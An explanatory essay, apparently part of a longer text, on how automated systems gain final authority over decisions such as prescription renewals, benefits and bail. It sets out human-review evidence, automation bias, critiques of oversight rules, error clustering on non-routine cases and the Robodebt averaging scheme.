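# When Automated Systems Move from Advising to Deciding: High-Stakes Decisions and Human Review

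## From flag to final decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that a clerk, doctor or judge would otherwise make, such as whether an insurer pays for an operation or a family receives a benefit. Hospitals, insurers, benefit agencies, courts and employers have used such software for decades, mostly as an aid. The software marks a case for attention with a flag, which can be an alert, a risk score or a recommendation, and a professional decides what to do. In an advisory system, a person must consider the output and make a decision before anything takes effect.

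Some organisations go further and give the system final decision authority, which is the power to produce decisions that take effect without a person approving them first. A handover is the change that gives a system this authority, over all cases or only some. The software may stay the same, with the only change being what happens to its output.

### One request, five arrangements

Prescription renewals make a good example, because they are common, mostly dull and now and then dangerous. Many patients on a long-term medicine learn that their refills have run out only when the pharmacy tells them, and the pharmacy may then ask the doctor for a renewal, as Drug Topics (2026), a trade publication for pharmacists, reports. Somebody has to judge whether the medicine is still right. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which concerns a pilot in which software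 renews prescriptions, lists what the judgement can depend on: recent blood tests, blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a pregnancy, an earlier bad reaction, a hospital's discharge summary. A full medical record may contain all of that. The fill record, a log of what pharmacies have dispensed, contains very little of it. (Renewing on the fill record alone is an old practice, though. Most US states let a pharmacist give an emergency refill of many medicines when the prescriber can't be reached.)

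A hypothetical 66-year-old man had taken chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, for three years when a hospital treated him for low sodium last month and stopped the drug. The discharge letter is in his full record, but the prescription still looks active in the fill record, so his pharmacy sends the usual refill request. The clinic's software can access only the fill record, which shows three years of on-time pickups.

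Suppose first that the system flags and a person decides. A patient's request arrives without a flag, since nothing in the fill record looks odd. The doctor still has to write the renewal herself, so she opens his record. She finds the letter, refuses the request and phones him.

If the system instead recommends and a person approves, the doctor receives a finished 90-day renewal with an approve button under it. She can still open the record, but she no longer has to do so to clear the task.

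In another version, the system decides unless a person objects in time. The renewal goes to the pharmacy at six the next evening unless the doctor stops it. This changes what happens when nobody acts. If the doctor is off sick, a request that needs her to press an approve button waits for her return, and a patient who really needs his pills might go without. With a deadline for objections, the renewal goes out anyway.

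The clinic can also let the system decide and have a doctor review a sample of the month's decisions afterwards. The renewal then reaches the pharmacy within a minute. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives a sampling rate of at least 10% a month for the last stage of a trial of an acne app. At 10%, the man's renewal has a one-in-ten chance of being reviewed, and he may have taken the drug for weeks by then. Sampling is much better at finding recurring faults. If the same fault affects 20 requests in a month, a random 10% sample has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of including at least one of them, though the doctor who reads it may still miss the fault.

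Finally, the system may decide alone. Nobody at the clinic looks at the renewal unless the man complains or falls ill. For protection, he depends on the pharmacist, his own memory of what the hospital told him, and whoever chose in advance which medicines the system may renew. US state and federal laws do not normally let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah's officials waived those requirements for their pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

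*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels for the automation of decisions and actions. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5, where the approve button belongs, it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. Level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto, which matches the deadline for objections. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the human, at level 8 it informs the human only on request, and at level 10 it ignores the human. The system that decides alone belongs somewhere from level 8 upwards. Sampling fits the scale badly, somewhere around levels 7 and 8, because the scale ranks what the computer reports to the operator and does not account for the share of cases the operator actually reads.

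Parasuraman and colleagues separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A flagging system may do nearly all of the analysis while the choice of action stays at or near level 1, the lowest level of automation. They proposed that designers judge each level mainly by its effect on the performance of the people involved, and then by the reliability of the automation and the harm a bad outcome would cause, rather than treat a higher level as better in itself.

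Final decision authority passes to the system between levels 5 and 6. Wilson, Swana and colleagues observe in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the levels in such scales usually differ in who goes first and in whether the machine waits for an instruction or acts until someone halts it.

### Authority on paper and in practice

All of this describes formal authority, meaning who must act under the organisation's rules before a decision takes effect. But a formally advisory system has de facto authority if people almost always adopt its output.

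Prescription renewals show how easily this happens. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a covering clinician in ordinary primary care often works through a queue of refill requests with limited attention to each patient's recent tests or changes in health, though the Office concedes that precise national data on the depth of these reviews are limited. A doctor who has eighty renewals waiting and can approve each with a click may renew the chlorthalidone just as the software alone would have.

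In 2017 Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. The briefing borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this situation. It is partly explained by automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking. Officers may also be protecting themselves, since an officer who overrides the system has to answer for it if the system turns out to have been right. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system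 is deciding and to supervise it accordingly.

A high rate of agreement does not show who is deciding. A doctor who checks every record and finds the software correct will agree with it about as often as one who approves every case without reading it. Their decisions differ only in the cases the software gets wrong, and few organisations know in advance which those are. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it sound safe, without explaining what the human does. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. That seems the right test, and it applies equally to a doctor with an approve button and one who reads a monthly sample.

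### Written rules and fitted patterns

The software behind any of these arrangements may be rule-based, learned or a mixture. In a rule-based system, people write the conditions, such as renewing a prescription if the drug is on the approved list, the patient collected the last supply on time and the latest blood test is less than twelve months old. For a learned system, developers fit a statistical model to a large number of past requests and what doctors did about each. The model then gives something like the probability that a doctor would approve a new request.

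Rule-based systems fail when the people who wrote them misstated a condition or did not foresee a situation, and the same failure then repeats. If the blood-test rule checks only the clinic's own laboratory, every patient who had the test elsewhere gets the same wrong answer. Because the error is consistent, an auditor can find it fairly easily by reading the condition, tracing a decision back to it, and trying invented patients on either side of each threshold. This gets harder as the rules multiply and interact, but the method stays the same.

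Machine-learning systems tend to fail when a new case resembles few of the cases they were trained on, or when the training cases were misleading. A model trained on approvals that reviewers made in a hurry will reproduce those hasty judgments. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, give examples from medical images. A prostate cancer tool struggled with particular variants of the disease, including foamy gland carcinoma. Image noise that a human would hardly notice can cause a model to make mistakes, yet the same kind of model can detect traces of cancer too small for humans to see. Because a model's mistakes are often different from a doctor's, they are harder for a doctor to anticipate.

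Nobody can find such a fault by reading the model, which may consist of millions of fitted numbers. Developers have to test it on cases not used to fit it, count the errors, and keep counting once it is in use, because patients and medical practice change. A low overall error count can still hide poor results on a kind of case that appears only three times in the test set. Many systems also attach a confidence score to each output. Ideally, wrong answers would get low scores, and sometimes they do, but neural networks, the most common kind of learned model for images and text, tend to be overconfident. Jia and colleagues also report no consensus on the best way to calculate the score.

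### Counting the errors

For either kind of system, the basic measures come from a table of four numbers. As an invented example, suppose a clinic receives 1,000 renewal requests, of which 50 need a doctor's attention and 950 are safe to renew.

| | Needs a doctor | Safe to renew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the request | 45 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 140 |
| System does not flag it | 5 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 860 |
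| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a flag on a case that did not need one. A false negative is a case that needed a flag and got none, like the man with the discharge letter. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing a flag that get one, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of cases not needing a flag that get none, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 45 of 140, or 32%.

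That last figure often surprises people because the system scores 90% on both sensitivity and specificity. It is low because harmless requests are so common that even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If only 10 requests in 1,000 needed a doctor, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, a predictive value of about 8%. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The system in the table classifies 900 requests correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly while missing every request that needed a doctor.

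A clinic that flags cases more readily usually gains sensitivity but loses specificity. The apparent balance depends on who judges the flags. In the Utah pilot, physicians considered 69% of the software's escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. That percentage is close to a positive predictive value, with the physicians' opinion used to decide whether each escalation was correct.

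The consequences of the errors in the table depend on how the system is used. If a doctor decides every request, she still sees the 5 that the system missed. If the system decides alone, those 5 patients get a medicine that somebody should have questioned. The 95 false positives each take a doctor a few minutes if a flag sends the request to her, but if a flag means refusal, 95 people go without medicine they should have had. A clinic that checks only flagged requests can calculate the system's positive predictive value but not its sensitivity, because the false negatives are among the unflagged requests, which nobody checks.

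### What makes a decision high-stakes

The stakes depend partly on how much harm an error could do. HealthDay reports that the head of the company behind the acne app defends it on the ground that its creams carry little risk, with redness, dryness or peeling the most likely side effects. An error with a blood thinner, by contrast, can cause internal bleeding. Severity also varies within a single task. Jia and colleagues point out that abnormal findings in a bowel biopsy range from minor changes that need no treatment to cancer. The stakes therefore depend on the particular output, and calling a whole system "low-risk" can hide a few outputs that are not.

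Whether an error can be reversed is a separate consideration. If the clinic wrongly refuses a renewal and corrects it the same afternoon, the patient has lost a few hours. A benefit agency can pay arrears to a family whose claim it wrongly rejected, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

It also matters whether the affected person can notice the error and contest it. People do not always know that software made a decision about them, as EDPS notes. A patient whose renewal is wrongly refused finds out at the pharmacy counter, but one whose prescription is wrongly renewed gets the pills he expected and has no reason to ask questions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who go on refilling without assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. A person who does notice an error still needs to know the reason for the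 decision and reach somebody with the power to change it. An error that is mild for each person can do a great deal of damage if it stays hidden and the system repeats it across thousands of cases.

An organisation that is considering handing a high-stakes decision to an automated system has three questions to answer. The first is how often the system errs on non-routine cases, which its rules or training data cover poorly because they are rare, atypical, incomplete or need discretion. The second is whether the professionals who work with the system will trust it as much as its record warrants, both before and after the handover. The third is whether the law allows software to make the final decision or requires human review, in which a person who can change the outcome examines the case.

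## What a human reviewer adds to a system's advice

Organisations usually keep a person in charge of an advisory system because they expect that person to catch its mistakes. To find out whether this works, they have to compare the expected harm from three arrangements: the person deciding alone, the person deciding with the system's advice, and the system deciding alone.

### Corrections and new errors

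Suppose a clinic's renewal software gets 50 of every 1,000 requests wrong. A doctor checks each output and, where she disagrees, overrides it by making a different decision. She corrects 15 of the 50 errors but also overturns 25 outputs that were right, so the clinic ends up with 50 − 15 + 25 = 60 wrong decisions. Without the software, the same doctor would have got 90 requests wrong.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
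|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 90 |
| Doctor with the system's advice | 60 |
| System alone | 50 |

The doctor makes 30 fewer errors with the system's advice than without it, but 10 more than the system makes alone. A clinic that compares only the doctor's results with and without advice will see an improvement and may well conclude that the doctor is catching the software's mistakes.

Adding a reviewer lowers the number of errors only if her overrides correct more errors than they create. This doctor made 40 overrides and was right in 15 of them, or 37.5%, when she needed to be right in more than half. (That threshold assumes two possible answers, renew or refuse. With several diagnoses to choose from, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another.)

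Being right in half of one's overrides is difficult because the system's right answers vastly outnumber its wrong ones. The doctor caught 15 of the system's 50 errors (30%) but spoiled 25 of its 950 right answers (2.6%), so she added more errors than she removed. To break even while catching 30% of the errors, she could spoil no more than about 1.6% of the right answers.

Errors also differ in the harm they do. If each of the 15 corrected errors would have put a patient in hospital and each of the 25 new ones delays a harmless renewal by a day, the doctor's review prevents much more harm than it causes. With 15 errors corrected and 25 introduced, review reduces total harm if the average corrected error is more than about 1.7 times (25/15) as harmful as the average new one. Review also takes up her working time and delays every other patient, which weakens the case for it.

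### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments that used different measures, the paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. That loss was 0.27 for tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options.

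The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One experiment in the collection used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for two of its tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone. In classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. This is a problem for anyone hoping that review will make a handover unnecessary, because the systems most likely to be considered for a handover already outperform the staff.

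Results vary a lot around these averages, though, and researchers chose the tasks partly for convenience. Most of the experiments also predate current models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI, which produces text and other content. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 results also allowed a comparison with AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the pooled results mix speed and creative quality with accuracy. Even so, the pattern is the same as in the older experiments, which barely overlap with the newer ones.

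In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4, a large language model, and left the rest with conventional resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. That review attributes part of the problem to physicians who dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

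*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a preprint since extended with newer systems, gave 101 US physicians six cases each, based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician wrote two plans without AI, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. Some never used the chat. Those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges and often left out good recommendations that the model had given them.

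If the physicians had added all of the assistant's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the assistant's alone, so the physicians knew things that the assistant's plans left out. The scoring may have been too harsh on the physicians, because busy doctors write short notes, and the other AI system that graded the plans often counted an action as missing if the writer implied it without stating it.

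*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts needed for the calculation in the clinic example. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. They then saw the answers from a system called CORA, with the texts it cited, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

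The same counts also show how the doctors' final answers compared with CORA's own. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, and wrong in 92. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, and in all 31 they had it first and kept it. But they ended with a wrong answer in 67 cases that CORA had got right, usually because they stuck to their own mistake. With advice, the doctors therefore made 92 − 31 + 67 = 128 errors, 36 more than CORA would have made alone.

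CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital can run on its own computers, and stronger models did better on the same kind of question. The task was an examination without patients, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without advice. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, accepts that AI alone can outperform doctors who have the same AI, but on tests that isolate complex reasoning from the breadth of clinical practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a model did not always beat the model alone, and they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

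### Judges and child-welfare workers

In practice, a reviewer often has facts about a case that test questions leave out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied US judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so Angelova, Dobbie and Yang could not simply count errors. They addressed this problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges who differ in leniency.

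"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. A court could therefore benefit from some judges' overrides even if overrides made its decisions worse overall. The comparison covers only the prediction of misconduct before trial, and a judge may have other legitimate reasons for a decision.

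In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate, with the help of a risk score calculated from administrative records. For a time, the software computed some of its inputs wrongly, so the workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

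The Allegheny study is evidence that people can catch a machine's errors without being told that something is broken. The call workers had heard the allegation and could look at the family's records themselves, so they had reason to doubt a score that didn't fit what they knew. Access to separate information would also explain why a minority of the judges did well, though neither study assigned that access at random. The Allegheny study doesn't show whether the workers made better decisions than a correctly functioning tool would have.

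### Automation bias and its causes

Automation bias first attracted attention in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of its size. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The accuracy with correct suggestions includes any help those suggestions gave, so the drop overstates the damage compared with having no suggestion, but it is still very large for people reading images in their own specialty.

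Time pressure is one cause. If the doctor with eighty renewals waiting sets aside an hour for them, she has 45 seconds for each, and opening the full record might use most of that. People defer more readily to outputs that are harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks. After enough requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

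When errors are rare, checking feels pointless. If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer sees an error once every 20 cases on average. If it makes 5, she sees one every 200 cases, and on most days she may see none. Each case she checks and finds correct is also evidence that the next will be correct, so laziness alone doesn't explain a gradual loss of attention.

A third cause is that the reviewer and the system often work from the same information. A doctor can catch the chlorthalidone error if she opens the man's full record. If her screen shows only the fill record that the software used, she has no reason to disagree, however alert she is, and extra time would not help much.

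Doctors do not always give in to automation bias. In the skin-disease study, physicians who began with the right answer kept it in 31 of the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong. Outside the laboratory, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which the researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. They compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not, and could hardly tell them apart. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what those doctors would have done with a wrong assessment, because the researchers compared the notes in general and did not look specifically at cases in which the chatbot had erred.

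### Whether oversight weakens as systems improve

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, turn these findings into an argument about when to use such systems at all. By the control problem they mean the tendency of people to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident when they supervise a reliable machine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

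1. A person can catch a system's errors only by attending to its decisions and being willing to contradict it.
2. People attend less, and defer more, when a system has performed well for a long time.
3. A better system performs well for longer and gives the person fewer occasions to step in.
4. So human oversight weakens as the system improves, and an organisation cannot count on it to catch the errors that remain.
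5. In a high-stakes decision, those errors may be unacceptable if the system is reliable enough to lull its supervisor but no better than a competent professional.
6. Such decisions should therefore not depend on the system, special circumstances aside, unless it is significantly better than people at that kind of decision.

The conclusion implies that a mediocre system with a supervisor is more worrying than an excellent system without one. Most organisations assume the reverse, and consider a mediocre system acceptable because it has a supervisor.

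Part of the argument holds even if the reviewer's attention never lapses. The doctor discussed earlier catches 30% of the software's errors and changes 2.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. If an upgrade cut the software's errors from 50 to 10 in 1,000 and she carried on as before, she would correct 3 errors and create 26, leaving 33. Her review would then more than triple the number of errors. To be useful, she would have to override the software far less often or far more accurately.

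Automation bias is dangerous when an organisation relies on a reviewer to catch errors and would not have accepted the system without her. The review itself does no damage. In this calculation, a doctor who approves everything the upgraded software produces leaves 10 errors, the same as the system alone, so her review adds delay and cost without preventing any harm.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, an empirical claim about people that may not hold everywhere. The Allegheny workers kept doubting wrong scores while using the tool in their daily work, but it is hard to say whether they would have done so with a much more accurate tool. The last step is open to a different objection, because a system can be better than people on average and worse on particular kinds of case. "Better than human" therefore has to hold for the kind of decision in question. Zerilli and colleagues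 allow for this by asking about the relevant domain or part of a domain. They also favour giving people and machines complementary tasks, so that a person is not left to watch a machine do something it does better.

### Whether oversight rules can legitimise faulty systems

Governments often permit the use of a risky algorithm on condition that an official oversees it. This condition assumes that officials can oversee the algorithm, but Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that the evidence contradicts that assumption. An agency can therefore comply with the rule without reducing the risk.

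Green also claims that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. If lawmakers and the public believe that someone is checking the decisions, an agency can adopt a system that it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits. Oversight policies, Green writes in a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". When the system then harms someone, the agency can blame the official who approved the decision. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before putting the algorithm into service.

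Several writers on medical AI have since reached similar conclusions. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in the *Lancet* Viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, say that human oversight of AI in health care works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection, according to a summary that Neil Pakenham-Walsh (2026) posted for the health network HIFA. They blame time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints, and they want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They add that in poorer countries with very large patient loads, a rule that assumes a clinician is always available is unrealistic and may increase risk. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II likewise argues that oversight of medical AI depends too much on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

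*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and the patient may come to harm if the tool was right. The clinic can describe her as the safeguard, even though accepting the flag is less work for her.

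Green's first point, that people oversee algorithms badly, has considerable experimental support, though the Allegheny result is an exception. His second point is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done without an oversight rule. Some might have refused the faulty system, but others might have bought it anyway and let it decide alone, and for those even weak review would have been an improvement. The argument seems strongest where an agency offers human review as its main reason for believing a system is safe but has never measured what the reviewers do.

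### Making review more effective

People who want to keep a human reviewer tend to attribute most of these failures to poor design. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a comment by Davy van de Sande and two co-authors, names four conditions for human judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Duke University's summary of the comment adds that organisations have to build these conditions into the working environment rather than leave them to individual vigilance. The doctor with 45 seconds and an approve button has the authority to challenge the system but largely lacks the other three.

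Better interfaces are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference in the older experiments. In the newer ones, people gained more from AI that came with explanations, but that analysis was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could account for the result.

The skin-disease study shows how an explanation can mislead a reviewer. When CORA was right and a physician was wrong, the physician adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, against 34% if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, the physician kept the correct answer 34.8% of the time if a citation seemed to support CORA, against 92% if none did. The 34.8% figure is imprecise because it represents 8 of 23 decisions, and the researchers did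 not vary the citations at random. A cited text can be about the right disease without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues propose testing interfaces that warn when the search found little and that distinguish sources that prove the answer from those that only match the subject.

Another proposal is to have the reviewer record an opinion before seeing the system's. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own, an effect known as anchoring. But the physicians in the skin-disease study had already committed to an answer, and those then shown a wrong answer with apparent support gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

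*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested with 70 clinicians whether an AI's opinion is more useful before or after the clinician's own. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and differed. According to a published digest of the trial, accuracy was 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. Both versions helped, and hearing the AI second brought no visible advantage in accuracy.

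Independent opinions do leave a record of every disagreement, so the organisation can send disputed cases to a second doctor instead of letting the first one silently defer to the software. But each case then needs a full unaided assessment, which removes much of the saving the organisation bought the software for.

Because real errors are rare, an organisation can test reviewers by seeding the queue with invented cases whose outputs are deliberately wrong and recording how many they catch. Airport security software does this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Seeding gives reviewers more errors to find, which should keep them more alert, and it lets the organisation estimate their catch rate, which is otherwise hard to measure. If the renewals doctor catches 15 of 50 seeded errors, her catch rate is probably between 17% and 43%. The clinic has to make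 sure that no seeded prescription reaches a pharmacy. It also has to make the fakes realistic, because a reviewer who learns to recognise them will score well on the test without catching more real errors.

Seeded errors do not show how many of the system's correct answers the doctor changes to wrong ones, but the clinic can find out by checking her 40 overrides. In the other 960 cases she accepted the system's output, so the result is the same as if the system had decided alone. A second doctor who has the full records, and does not know which answer came from the software, could judge the 40 cases in an afternoon or two.

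## Errors on non-routine cases

A single error rate, such as the 50 wrong renewals per 1,000 in the clinic example, doesn't show who gets the wrong decisions. Errors often cluster in non-routine cases. Suppose a benefit agency gives a system 10,000 cases, 2% of them non-routine, and the system gets 0.5% of the routine cases and 20% of the non-routine cases wrong.

| | Cases | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
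|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,800 | 0.5% | 49 |
| Non-routine | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.89% | 89 |

The agency can truthfully report that its system is right more than 99% of the time, even though about 45% of the errors (40 of 89) fall on the 2% of people whose cases are non-routine. Each of them has a one-in-five risk of a wrong decision, 40 times the risk for everyone else. They may well be the same people at every review, because someone with a rare illness or irregular work is likely to be a non-routine case each time.

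Comparing averages can also lead the agency to hand over cases that it should have kept. Suppose its caseworkers get 1% of routine cases and 5% of non-routine cases wrong, for a total of 98 + 10 = 108 errors. Handing every case to the system would reduce the total to 89. Errors on routine cases would fall from 98 to 49, but errors on the 200 non-routine cases would rise from 10 to 40. The agency could avoid that rise by giving the system only the routine cases, provided it could tell in advance which ones were routine.

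A falling average error rate also does not mean that the 2% of claimants with non-routine cases are any better off. If developers halve the error rate on routine cases, total errors drop from 89 to about 65, but non-routine claimants still face 40 errors, now 62% of the total. The average can also get worse with no change to the software. If a recession brings in many people with irregular work and the non-routine share grows from 2% to 10%, the overall error rate rises from 0.89% to 2.45%.

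### What makes a case non-routine

Several different problems can make a case non-routine, and the remedy depends on which of them is at work.

Learned systems have few examples of rare conditions to train on. These conditions also often fall outside clinical guidelines, according to *MedUPS* (2026), which presents a training method for uncommon medical cases. Rule-based systems are therefore likely to fail on them too, since medical rules tend to come from guidelines. Doctors also struggle with rare conditions, and a family doctor may never see a particular disease in her career. But she can often tell when she doesn't recognise a condition, and *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) notes that physicians in that position often search for reports of similar patients.

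When data are missing or contradictory, a rule-based system still has to follow some branch of its rules. Whoever wrote the rules has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, whether a blank counts for or against the person. A learned model will often produce a score anyway, sometimes after the software has filled the gap with a typical value. A caseworker can phone the person to check, but if she doesn't have time, she also has to guess.

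Changes in the population mainly affect learned systems. A model fitted to one hospital's patients may do badly at another hospital, or at the same one ten years later. A rule that states a legal test stays correct for new applicants as long as the test is unchanged, although a threshold chosen to suit last decade's claimants can go out of date. Experienced staff also have old habits, but they talk to the new patients or claimants and may notice the change.

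Some facts are missing from every record the system can use. Rule-based and learned systems cannot take these facts into account, however large the model. People cannot either, unless they have another source, as the Allegheny call workers did.

Finally, some rules call for discretion, for example about whether a claimant meant to deceive the agency or had a good excuse for a late form. Programmers writing a rule-based system have to replace that judgement with something a computer can check, such as whether a reply arrived within ten days. A learned system can only imitate past judgements. Competent officials may also disagree about these cases, so it isn't always clear what should count as an error.

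More training data can help with rare conditions and changed populations, but someone has to investigate when a relevant fact was never recorded. Automated systems in Australia and Michigan made decisions against hundreds of thousands of people without anyone investigating. Both systems were rule-based, and much of the damage came from rules that worked as their designers intended.

### Robodebt: an average in place of the facts

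From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover overpaid social security. By law, the amount of many benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings fortnightly to Centrelink, the benefits office. Employers reported pay to the tax office for a longer period, often a whole tax year.

Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the settlement of a class action, sets out what the software did with the two sets of figures:

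1. It divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with the income the person had reported.
2. If the comparison indicated an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the income information by a certain date.
3. If the person supplied nothing, or too little to explain the difference, it treated the averaged figure as the person's real income.
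4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and demanded repayment of the difference.

A hypothetical casual worker earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and drew benefits in the other 13, when she had no work and truthfully reported no income. Her employer correctly reported A$26,000 for the year. The software averaged this to A$1,000 a fortnight, which was wrong by A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. It therefore treated her as having concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

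The size of the debt depends on the income test. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. The software would calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty would raise the demand to A$6,435, even though she owed nothing.

Suppose a colleague earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. The employer would report the same A$26,000 for him, and averaging that total would give his correct fortnightly income. Because the two workers' totals are identical, no calculation from that figure alone could have fixed the scheme.

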